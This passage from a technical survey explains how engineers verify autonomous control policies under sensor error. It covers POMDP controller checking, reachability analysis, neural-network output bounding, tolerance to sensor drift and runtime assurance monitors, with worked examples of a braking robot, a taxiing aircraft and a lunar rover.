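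They also found that intervals can allow incorrect movement probabilities when one transition combines a movement with a reading. Suppose a robot moves to cell A or cell B with probability 0.5 each, and its sensor misreads 10% to 30% of the time in either cell. Of the four combined outcomes, "A, misread" and "B, misread" each have a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and "A, correct" and "B, correct" each have a probability between 0.35 and 0.45. The algorithm could choose the maximum for both A outcomes and the minimum for both B outcomes. These add up to 1, but they imply that the robot reaches A 60% of the time instead of 50%. Kraske and colleagues avoid this by splitting each transition into two, one for the movement and one for the reading.

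### Checking a policy is easier than finding one

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts checking an existing policy, which is all validation has to do, with designing one. Checking whether a given finite-state controller stays safe with more than a required probability takes polynomial time in the sizes of the model and the controller. When the policy sees only observations and there is no time limit, whether any policy meets this requirement is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every model.

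Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy exceeds the required probability, so does one with finite memory, so the obstacle isn't a need for infinite memory. Their proof starts with the beliefs from which some policy can stay safe forever. Runs that never fail reach such a belief with probability 1. So if a policy exceeds the required probability, its probability of having reached such a belief must also exceed it by some finite step. A policy with finite memory can copy the original up to that step and then switch to one that stays safe.

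A program could therefore try every finite-state controller in turn and would eventually find one that works, if one exists. If none exists, the program would run forever, so while it is still running, we can't tell whether it will ever stop.

Chakraborty and colleagues use the easier problem, checking a controller, to help with the harder one, finding a controller. A learning algorithm builds a controller from a planner's output, and Storm checks it. If the controller fails, the learning algorithm uses the failing runs from Storm to choose where to run the planner again. In one example, a robot on a grid four cells wide must avoid bad cells and stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The first controller always moves right, so it leaves the grid in four steps with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and fails the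 check. The second moves right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. It passes because it avoids bad cells and stays on the grid with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729.

### Turning a neural policy into a finite-state controller

If a neural policy has no memory and the set of observations is finite, a validator can run the network once on each observation and record the action probabilities in a table. Recurrent networks are harder because their memory, like a belief, has infinitely many possible values. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract a finite-state controller in four steps:

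1. Train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator.
2. Record its observations and actions in many simulated runs.
3. Train a second network to choose the same actions with a memory that has only a few possible values.
4. Feed every combination of memory value and observation into the second network, and record its action and memory probabilities in a table.

The table is a finite-state controller, so Storm can check it exactly. This comparison covers three tasks in which the aim is to reach a goal. The program SAYNT searches for a controller using the model directly. The network's results are estimates from 512 simulations, and the other two columns are exact.

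| Task | States | Network | Extracted controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The extracted controllers needed only three memory values to do almost as well as the networks. SAYNT did better on one of the smaller models, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks.

Extraction lost more performance when Hudák and colleagues wanted one controller to work across thousands of variants of an obstacle-avoidance task. The performance gap between the network and its extracted controller grew as the network improved. The gap disappeared when they let the second network keep a continuous memory, so the limit on memory had caused it.

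Storm's result applies to the extracted controller, not to the original network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller. The second network learns from sampled runs, and it may behave differently from the original after a sequence of observations that those runs don't contain. If the original fails once in a million runs, a few thousand sampled runs will probably include no failures.

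The method also needs a finite list of observations. The evade task has 158,000, but a camera can produce far more images than any table could hold. For a camera-guided vehicle, the sensor model therefore has to include the perception network, so that the policy receives one of a short list of possible estimates.

### Cutting a continuous system into cells

Position and speed are continuous, so an engineer has to divide them into cells before using any of these methods. Peper and colleagues do this for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from images. They divide position into intervals of 0.05 and speed into intervals of 0.005, which gives about 1,000 cells. Combining each cell with each of 11 ranges of estimation error gives about 11,000 states.

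Different points in the same cell can lead to different next cells. The simplest approach is to treat every point in a cell as if it were at the centre, but this can hide a failure. Suppose a robot moves 0.4 metres per step towards an edge, and the cells are one metre wide. If it starts at the centre of the cell between 2 and 3 metres from the edge, it moves from 2.5 to 2.1 metres, which is still in the same cell. In the model the robot therefore stays in that cell forever, and the computed failure probability is 0 even if its sensor never works.

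A sound model instead includes every next cell that any point in the current cell could reach, and uses the worst case. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but the bound can be far too high. Suppose another robot starts 2.9 metres from the edge, moves 0.6 metres per step, and misreads 10% of the time, independently at each step. Its brakes always hold. It goes over the edge only after five misreadings in a row, so the true failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With cells one metre wide, the worst case moves the robot one cell closer at every step, so three misreadings are enough and the computed probability is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The bound is 100 times too high because the model does not record where in the cell the robot was.

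Peper and colleagues find the possible next cells by calculating where the corners of each cell lead. This is safe only if no point inside the cell moves further than the corners do. A neural policy that changes its action partway across a cell could violate this condition. They also divide the permitted error in their confidence intervals among the 11 error ranges, but not among the roughly 1,000 cells, so the simple rule used for the braking robot doesn't guarantee that all the intervals hold at once.

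Smaller cells lose less information. Cells 0.1 metres wide would give the exact answer for the second robot, because every point in a cell would then move to the same next cell. More generally, small cells work well when nearby states have similar probabilities for what happens next. Abate, Amin and colleagues rely on a continuity assumption of this kind in *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. A policy that switches abruptly from advancing to braking violates the assumption at the switching point, so an engineer may need finer cells there.

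Finer cells need more memory and more labelled readings. Halving the cell width in six variables multiplies the number of cells by 64.

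## Proving that no failure can occur when errors are bounded

To prove that no failure can occur, rather than estimate its probability, a validator can use reachability analysis, which tracks every state the system might be in. It starts with every allowed initial state, applies every allowed disturbance for one step to get every possible next state, and repeats. If all these states, called the reachable set, include no failure state, no failure can happen within the assumed bounds.

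If the braking robot can have at most one error in a run, either a misreading or a slide, the state has to include whether an error has happened yet.

| Steps taken | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 0 | cell 3, no error yet |
| 1 | cell 2, no error yet |
| 2 | halted at cell 2, or moving at cell 1 with the error used up |
| 3 | halted at cell 2, or halted at cell 1 |

Cell 0 never appears, so the robot is safe under this assumption. But the assumption is false in 0.86% of runs, and these are exactly the runs that fail, because the robot goes over the edge in any run with two errors.

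### A set that shrinks

When the state is continuous, nobody can list the possible states, but a few numbers can describe the whole set. Suppose a delivery robot follows a painted line and must stay within 1 metre of it. Its distance from the line is x, with negative values on the left. At each step, the robot measures x with an error e of at most 0.4 metres and corrects half of what it measured, while the uneven floor pushes it sideways by w, at most 0.1 metres:

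x' = x + u + w, where u = −0.5(x + e)

Substituting u gives x' = 0.5x − 0.5e + w. If x is at most r metres from the line, x' is at most 0.5r + 0.2 + 0.1 metres from it. Starting from r = 1, this bound shrinks to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and approaches 0.6.

The first step already proves that the robot is safe forever. Every state within 1 metre leads to a state within 0.8 metres, which is still within 1 metre, so the same argument applies at every later step. A set that the system cannot leave is called an invariant set.

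The same calculation shows how much sensor error the robot can tolerate. With errors of up to E metres, the first step gives 0.5 + 0.5E + 0.1, which is at most 1 when E is at most 0.8. Above 0.8, the robot can fail. With an error of 0.9, a robot at x = 1 measures 0.1, corrects by only 0.05, and may be pushed to 1.05.

The proof works only if the calculation keeps the link between u and x. Suppose a tool computes that u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, then adds this range to the range of x. The result is 1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.8 metres, and the next steps give 3.0 and 4.8. The proof fails because the calculation includes a case the policy would never produce, in which the robot is at the right-hand edge and steers hard to the right.

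### Boxes and the wrapping effect

The simplest way to store a set is as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each variable. A box can't represent links between variables, so it often has to include states that the system can't reach.

Suppose each step of a system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin. An upright square of possible states centered on the origin stays the same size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If a tool replaces the set with such a box after each step, the box is four times as wide as the original square after four steps, although the true set is back where it started. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

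Other representations reduce it by storing more than a range for each variable:

| Representation | What it stores | What it cannot represent exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a range for each variable | links between variables |
| Zonotope | a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by a number from −1 to 1 | curved or lopsided sets |
| Star set | the same, with linear inequalities that the multipliers must satisfy | curved sets |
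| Taylor model | a polynomial in the starting state, plus a range for the remaining error | whatever the polynomial leaves out, which widens the range |

We can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and directions. A zonotope also keeps the link between x and u that the line-following robot needs. If we write x = a₁, e = 0.4a₂ and w = 0.1a₃, with each multiplier between −1 and 1, then u = −0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂ and x' = 0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂ + 0.1a₃. Adding the sizes of the coefficients in x' gives the correct bound of 0.8.

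Li and colleagues compared their tool Verse, which uses boxes, with CORA, which uses zonotopes, and JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes and Taylor models. They summed the widths of the final set in every direction and divided by the same sum for the initial set. On a model of a gearbox whose parts repeatedly collide, this ratio was 1,915 for Verse, 17.6 for CORA and 2.18 for JuliaReach. Verse computes a new box at every collision, so the error compounds. But on a seven-variable benchmark without collisions, Verse had the smallest final set and took 0.9 seconds, compared with 13 for JuliaReach and 154 for CORA.

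How the engineer writes the model can matter as much as the choice of tool. Li and colleagues modeled the same policy, which acts 100 times a second, in two ways. When they put the repeated measurements inside the simulated motion, the reachable set grew by a factor of 1.21 in one second. When they made each measurement a separate transition, Verse had to enclose the set in a new box each time, and the set grew by a factor of 105.

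### Bounding a neural network's output

If the policy is a neural network, the tool has to bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs. Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a common building block that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂

The true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each unit separately, giving 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂, so it can only bound y between −1 and 2.

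Linear relaxation instead encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which keeps the link to x. Here h₁ is exactly x + 1, and h₂ lies between the lines x and 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting gives

0.5x + 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1

which is the correct range, 0 to 1. The choice of lines matters. The flat line 0 also lies below h₂, but using it instead of x raises the upper bound on y from 1 to 2. The method α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the final bounds. If they are still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem, for example into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and bounds each part separately.

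Star sets can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting the set in two where the input changes sign. But each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of pieces, so tools usually approximate in large networks.

Tools that use these techniques compete every year to verify neural networks outside a closed loop. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Second place went to vibecheck, which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months for two researchers at Stony Brook University.

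A method that is sound in theory can still give a wrong answer if its software has a bug or rounds numbers carelessly. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains failures designed to be hard for ordinary searches to find, which exposes tools that declare a false property proved. Rounding also complicated the judging, because earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool's proof and another's counterexample could then both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to satisfy the original conditions exactly before it can invalidate a proof.

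### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids wrapping by computing a number for every state instead of pushing a set forward. The engineer defines a function l(x), such as the distance to the edge of a runway, that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. The value V(x) is the lowest l that any possible errors and disturbances can cause on a run from x. In specification terms, this is the run's worst-case robustness. Failure is possible from states where V is zero or negative, which form the backward reachable set, and impossible from all other states.

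For a system that moves in steps, the calculation starts with V = l and repeatedly applies

V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x') that any allowed error or disturbance can bring about

For the line-following robot, l(x) = 1 − |x|. If the robot starts on the line, the worst errors can push it 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525 metres away, approaching 0.6, so V(0) is 0.4. If it starts at x = 0.9, it is closest to failure at the start, so V(0.9) is 0.1.

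In continuous time, the rule becomes a differential equation:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, where H = min ∇V · h(x, d, e)

Here h is the rate at which the closed-loop system changes state, d is the disturbance and e is the sensor error. The Hamiltonian H gives the fastest rate at which the allowed errors and disturbances can drive the system towards lower values of V.

The standard form of this theory assumes that the policy sees the true state and picks the best possible action. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts the theory to a fixed policy that sees only an estimate of the state. It joins the sensor, the policy and the motion into one closed-loop system, so only the errors and disturbances vary. For a simple policy, the minimum in H is computed exactly. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN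 is used to bound the possible actions at each state separately, which keeps the link between state and action that the failed proof for the line-following robot lost.

The main drawback is memory use. Software solves the equation on a grid, and each added variable multiplies the number of grid points, just as it multiplies the number of states in a finite model. The grid solution is also approximate, so a strict proof requires a bound on its error, especially where V is close to zero.

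### The taxiing aircraft and its error bound

Lin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The policy sets the turning rate to

u = tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

where the hats mark the network's estimates. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds.

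To choose the error bounds, the researchers ran the network on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and measured its errors. They then computed the backward reachable set for bounds with different coverages (the share of measured errors inside the bound). Each calculation took at most two seconds. An aircraft that starts on the centreline is provably safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but at 0.997 the worst errors can push it off the runway. Near full coverage, including a few more errors can make the bound much wider, because the errors still outside are the largest.

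Lin and colleagues also used the method to improve the policy, repeating the calculation for many pairs of the two constants in the formula and finding some that are safe at 0.997. They examined two policies that fail. One reacts too strongly to its estimated distance from the centreline, so a wrong estimate makes it overcorrect and leave the runway. The other reacts too strongly to its estimated heading, so it can drift off course while its estimates show it as aligned.

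A coverage of 0.9968 sounds close to certainty, but it leaves one reading in about 310 outside the bound. If an aircraft takes 20 readings and their errors are independent, all of them stay inside with probability

0.9968²⁰ = 0.94

In the other 6% of runs, at least one reading has an error outside the bound, so the proof doesn't apply. With ten readings a second for 20 seconds, all 200 errors would stay within the bound in only 53% of runs.

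The 6% is only an upper limit on the failure rate, because no run can fail while its errors stay within the bound. The actual rate is probably lower, since the proof allows for the worst errors at every moment and an aircraft that gets one bad reading will usually recover. Even if the errors depend on one another, the limit can't exceed 20 × 0.32% = 6.4%.

To lower this limit to one in a million for 20 readings, an engineer would need a coverage of 99.999995%. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating this coverage would take about 60 million independent readings, all within the bound. The bound would probably have to be much wider, and the aircraft would have to be provably safe with it. Coverage at a real airport may also differ from coverage measured in a flight simulator.

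These figures assume that 0.9968 is the share of images in which both errors are within their bounds. If it is instead the share for each error separately, up to 0.64% of images could have at least one error out of bounds, and the 94% could fall to 88%.

### A rover that drives in the dark

The second study by Lin and colleagues is based on a NASA concept for a rover that drives through the lunar night. The rover tracks its position with a camera, and its error grows while its headlights are off, by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction and 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the lights resets the error but uses a lot of energy.

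One study tested a planning policy stored on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network's backward reachable set was larger, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose. The planner's worst errors could be computed exactly, which also made it possible to produce real runs that end in a collision.

They then checked the planner by ordinary simulation, with 10,000 runs from every state on the grid and sensor errors drawn uniformly within the bounds. The estimate barely changed after the first 1,000 runs, which would normally suggest it was reliable. But the simulations missed many of the states from which the worst errors cause a collision.

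For example, if the line-following robot's sensor error can reach 0.9 metres, a robot that starts on the line can be more than 1 metre away after four steps, but only if every error and every push is close to its maximum and in the same direction. If the errors and pushes are drawn independently from uniform distributions, this happens about once in six billion runs. An engineer could reasonably ignore such a rare failure if real errors were independent, but a badly mounted camera can give nearly the same error at every step, which can make the failure much more likely.

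Lin and colleagues also used the method to decide when the rover needs its lights. For each state, they computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state that is unsafe even with perfect position estimates. When the rover turned on its lights just before then, it stayed safe when starting from points that had previously led to collisions.

In a simpler version with one obstacle, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the motion. NNV's backward reachable set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV computed a new box at every step, so the wrapping effect grew with time. Without these boxes, the ratio for a one-second horizon fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so fast that longer horizons were impractical.

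The larger set is correct, but it means NNV fails to certify many states that the other method proves safe. The comparison also suits a grid method because the rover has only three variables.

### Proofs that start from the image

The aircraft proof replaces the camera and its network with a bound on their error, but a proof can also include the camera's images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for simulated tasks with simple graphics, including one in which a neural network controls two linked arms from an image of the arms.

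Their method first separates the picture into objects, here the two arms. The state determines how each object moves in the picture. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, for example, its part of the image rotates by some angle in that range. The method then works in three stages:

1. For each object, compute a lower and an upper limit on every pixel, as linear functions of the object's rotation and position.
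2. Combine the objects into limits on the complete image, taking into account which object is in front.
3. Pass these limits through the policy's network and the equations of motion to get the next set of states.

The result covers every image the simulator could draw, so the proof doesn't depend on a learned image generator. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, the first two stages took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task. The sets became looser over time, and for the linked arms this happened faster with larger images. The method also requires scenes that separate neatly into objects with known movements, and a real street doesn't separate that way.

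Geng and colleagues use a learned generator instead, so their proofs hold only for the generator's model of the camera. They compared four ways of bounding the generator and the policy's network together. For the braking car, the table gives the average width of the proven bounds on robustness and the average time per set of starting states.

| Method | Width of the range | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
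| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Fast linear relaxation | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| CROWN (slower linear relaxation) | 0.23 | 98 |
| Star sets | 0.21 | 149 |

The main experiments used the fast linear relaxation because covering all the starting states takes thousands of calculations. On average across the four tasks, the images and the network caused between 67% and 78% of the excess width, and the motion caused the rest.

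### Why "not proved" does not mean "unsafe"

A reachability tool can return three answers. If the whole computed set is safe, the property is proved. If the tool finds a run that fails, the property is false. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the computed set includes failure states that the system may or may not be able to reach. The tool returns "unknown" for the line-following robot when the calculation ignores the link between u and x, even though the robot is safe.

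Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an unknown answer. A group of starting states can be mixed, meaning some lead to failure and others don't, so no single answer is correct for all of them. Or it can be loose, meaning every state has the same outcome but the computed set is too large to prove it. Splitting the group helps in both cases, but the best place to split differs.

For a mixed group, they split where a model fitted to 1,000 simulations predicts that the outcome changes. For a loose group, they simulate a run from the centre of each possible half and split along the variable that makes the policy's actions differ most. The simulations only affect where a group is split, so a bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Splitting this way left 8% of the starting states unresolved after 800 seconds on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, compared with 22%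 when they halved every variable. For the braking car, 56% were still unresolved.

The latest competition for neural networks in closed loops shows how much an unknown answer depends on the tool. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. Three of the tools gave these results:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
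| Double pendulum, first policy | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Drone with four rotors | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

CORA could not certify the first pendulum policy and JuliaReach could not certify the drone, so an engineer may need both tools. Training can also make a policy much easier to verify. In the obstacle task, CORA verified the robust version, which was trained on sets of states, about 180 times faster than the version trained on single points.

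No tool proved the docking benchmark as stated, although simulations suggest that the policy is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove the docking benchmark after halving the range of starting speeds. CORA proved a cart-and-pole benchmark only after cutting the range of every starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

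All the policies in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, while the benchmarks for networks in isolation include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In a closed loop, the tool has to bound the network again at every step, and any overestimate in its bounds carries over to the next step. The cart-and-pole policy acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps.

Even a definite answer depends on the model's assumptions. In one benchmark, a simplified version of ACAS X, a neural network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that no near collision occurs within ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both tools found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft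 closer together.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that a policy reacts continuously, but policies in the benchmarks act at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum whose policy acts every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the specification holds. immrax found that the same policy violates the specification when it reacts continuously.

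## Testing whether the result survives a wrong model

All the estimates and proofs in the previous sections are about models, so they apply to the real system only as far as the models describe it accurately. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* that a proof guarantees nothing once the real environment does something that the model leaves out.

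The braking robot shows how much this can matter. Its table treats misreadings at cells 2 and 1 as independent. Suppose that in fog a misreading at cell 2 raises the chance of one at cell 1 from 1% to 50%. The failure probability is then

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.0595 = 0.055

or 5.5% instead of 0.86%. More simulation can't reveal the error, because the simulator uses the same table. A million runs would give a 95% interval of about 0.84% to 0.88%.

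Labelled readings taken in the fog, where the sensor misreads at cell 1 about 6% of the time overall, could reveal the problem. But testing each cell separately isn't enough, because dependence between misreadings can raise the failure probability even when both average rates are right, as in the muddy lens example.

### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

An engineer often can't say how far a sensor will drift over its lifetime. Kraske and colleagues therefore start from the worst acceptable result and compute how much sensor error the policy can tolerate. Their measure, δ, is the largest change allowed in any observation probability. All the probabilities may change at once, as long as they still sum to 1 in every state.

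If the braking robot may fail in at most 1% of runs, δ solves

(0.05 + 0.95(0.10 + δ)) × (0.05 + 0.95(0.01 + δ)) = 0.01

which multiplies out to

0.9025 δ² + 0.194275 δ − 0.0013725 = 0

The positive solution is δ = 0.0068, so both misreading rates can rise by at most 0.68 percentage points, to 10.68% and 1.68%. A hundred labelled readings per cell are too few to rule out rates of 17.6% and 5.4%.

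The repaired policy, which brakes on its second step whatever the sensor reads, reaches the 1% limit only when the sensor misreads 15.8% of the time at cell 1, so its tolerance is 14.8 percentage points. The repair cut the failure rate to about a third of its earlier value and raised the tolerance more than twentyfold. Comparing only the failure rates would not show the gain in tolerance. Kraske and colleagues give a similar example from a factory. One inspection policy uses a machine that is right 99% of the time, and another is designed for one that is right 90.2% of the time. Both accept about one in 100 faulty parts, but the second policy tolerates much more measurement error.

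Larger systems have no simple equation for δ, so the algorithm finds it by bisection. Raising δ only adds possible sensors, so the worst case can never improve. The algorithm starts with the range 0 to 1 and computes the worst case at the midpoint. If the result is acceptable, it keeps the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. For the braking robot, the first seven midpoints, from 0.5 down to 0.0078, fail, and the eighth, 0.0039, passes. Finding δ to within 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings.

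Kraske and colleagues define two variants, which correspond to the shared and separate error rates described earlier. In the fixed variant, which they call "sticky", the observation probabilities for each state and action never change. In the history-dependent variant, these probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the tolerance is either the same as in the fixed variant or lower. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, but Kraske and colleagues prove that for a policy with finite memory, the errors need only depend on the contents of that memory. The worst case can then be computed from an interval Markov chain.

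The fixed variant can't represent the fog, because the misreading rate at cell 1 depends on what happened at cell 2. The history-dependent variant can, but the fog is then a change of 49 points. For the braking robot, both variants give 0.68 points, because the worst case sets every rate to its maximum whatever came before. The result therefore holds however the robot's misreadings depend on each other, as long as the chance of a misreading never rises more than 0.68 points above its value in the table, even just after another misreading.

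If each worst-case calculation is exact, the algorithm is guaranteed to return a δ that the policy tolerates and that is within the user's chosen precision of the largest such δ. The software computes the worst case only to within 10⁻⁷, so the result could miss the limit by that much.

The table gives the tolerance, in percentage points, for three standard test problems in the history-dependent variant. The loss is a share of the policy's expected score.

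| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for a tiger before opening one of two doors | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Deciding when to feed a crying baby | 2.7 | 14 | 50 |
| Rover checking rocks from a distance | 14 | 71 | 100 |

The rover's tolerance reaches 100 points because even the worst possible sensor lowers its score by only 35%. As a check, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random sensors from the extremes of each allowed range, and none lowered the score more than the computed worst case.

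The fixed variant is more realistic for a sensor with a constant fault, but it takes much longer to compute. On a 7-by-7 version of the rock problem, the computation took about three and a half hours, even with runs limited to 35 steps, while the history-dependent variant took six minutes. The two variants may still give similar results. In the example of a rover judging whether it can cross sand, the tolerance for a 10% loss was 10.8 points with fixed errors and 10.1 with history-dependent ones.

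A single δ doesn't show which readings matter most. The braking robot stays within the failure limit if the misreading rate rises by up to 2.4 percentage points in cell 2 alone, but only up to 1.0 in cell 1 alone. The method also assumes that the sensor never gives a reading that the original model rules out, such as a blank for which the policy has no action. It doesn't test for errors in the environment model either. If the brakes slip 6% of the time instead of 5%, the robot fails in 1.07% of runs, which exceeds the limit even with no change in the sensor.

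### Whether a verified model fits a new environment

A system often moves to places where nobody collected the original data. The nested guarantee that Peper and colleagues compute is meant for this case. Their method has three steps:

1. Build the model. In the original environment, record many sensor estimates in each cell of the state space and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each size of error. With confidence 1 − α, the resulting set of models contains the real system.
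2. Verify it. A model checker finds the lowest probability, 1 − β, with which any system in that set meets the specification.
3. Validate it. Collect data in the new environment, use Bayes' rule to find which error probabilities are plausible there, and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that they lie within the old intervals.

Suppose the braking robot moves to a new warehouse. Its interval for misreadings at cell 2, from 100 readings in the old one, is 4.9% to 17.6%. With a flat prior, 100 readings in the new warehouse give these probabilities that the true rate there lies within the old interval:

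| Misreadings in 100 new readings | Probability that the old interval holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | 72% |
| 25 | 3% |

Suppose the sensor misreads 15 times at cell 2 and once in another 100 readings at cell 1, where the old interval holds with probability 98%. Both intervals then hold with probability 0.72 × 0.98, or about 70%. No robot whose misreading rates lie within the intervals fails in more than 2.2% of runs, so we can be 70% confident that at least 97.8% of runs in the new warehouse are safe. The 97.8% accounts for chance within runs, while the 70% is our confidence that the model fits. In the other 30% of cases, the method gives no limit on the failure rate.

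Peper and colleagues tested the method on the simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill, using noisy images. They report that, from two starting points, the car has at least a 99.91% probability of reaching the top within 200 steps. At both points, the car is only a few steps from the top and already moving towards it at or near full speed. The figure therefore doesn't measure performance on the hard part of the task, which is getting out of the valley.

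Peper and colleagues tested changed environments only on a simpler system, an agent walking to a waypoint whose position it estimates with some error. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. In four sets of data from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the confidence that the model fit the data was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant offset in the estimates, success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was 0 in all ten. The method therefore detected changes large enough to break the guarantee. They left out smaller offsets because they couldn't establish whether the model covered those environments, so it is unknown how well the method detects subtle changes.

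The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires. It is the median over all cells, chosen because a few cells with little data would otherwise lower it. Up to half the cells can have lower confidence than the median, but the theorem requires the whole model to fit. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest confidence of any cell as the conservative choice, but even that can exceed the chance that every cell fits. If 1,000 independent cells each have a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that they all fit is about 0.004%.

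### Monitoring the assumptions during operation

Conditions can also change after testing ends, so engineers add monitors that check the assumptions while the system runs. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. These facts have 16 combinations, but the model checker considers only 12 if engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once. The software may pass that check and still crash when a real driver presses both.

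They write the assumption once and compile it into both the environment model for the proof and a monitor for the running system, so the monitor checks exactly the assumption used in the proof. A violation during testing shows developers that their model is wrong, and a violation in operation can activate a failsafe.

The failsafe usually uses the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is threatened. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its use in self-driving cars. The response can also be gradual. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the monitor first modifies or blocks single actions, then hands over control completely if the assumptions behind the main controller stop holding.

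This design is attractive because engineers can retrain the main controller without repeating the safety argument, since safety depends on the monitor and the fallback. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when this works, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates the necessary conditions.

The fallback also has to start early enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, and says that confusing the two is a common error. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, a monitor that takes half a second to react has to start reacting at least 35 metres from a stationary obstacle.

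The braking robot could have a wheel counter that measures its position independently. Whenever the sensor reads "far" at cell 2 or 1, its reading conflicts with the counter's, and a monitor applies the brakes. The robot then goes over the edge only if the brakes slip twice, which happens in 0.25% of runs. If the monitor reacts one step late, the figure is 0.77%. Neither figure changes in the fog, but both depend on the wheel counter being right, which it may not be if the wheels slip.

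Some assumptions are about rates, so a single reading can't violate them. Suppose a monitor on a robot with the original policy counts misreadings at cell 2 and raises an alarm if there are at least 18 in 100 approaches. At the normal rate of 10%, it raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the rate doubles, it detects the change 73% of the time, and the robot goes over the edge an average of 1.4 times during the 100 approaches. Lowering the threshold to 15 raises the detection rate to 92% but also raises the false alarm rate to 7%. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting such thresholds by weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and the workload of the people who review the alarms.

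*GURU* (2026) warns that a neural network's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

### Comparing simulation with real trials

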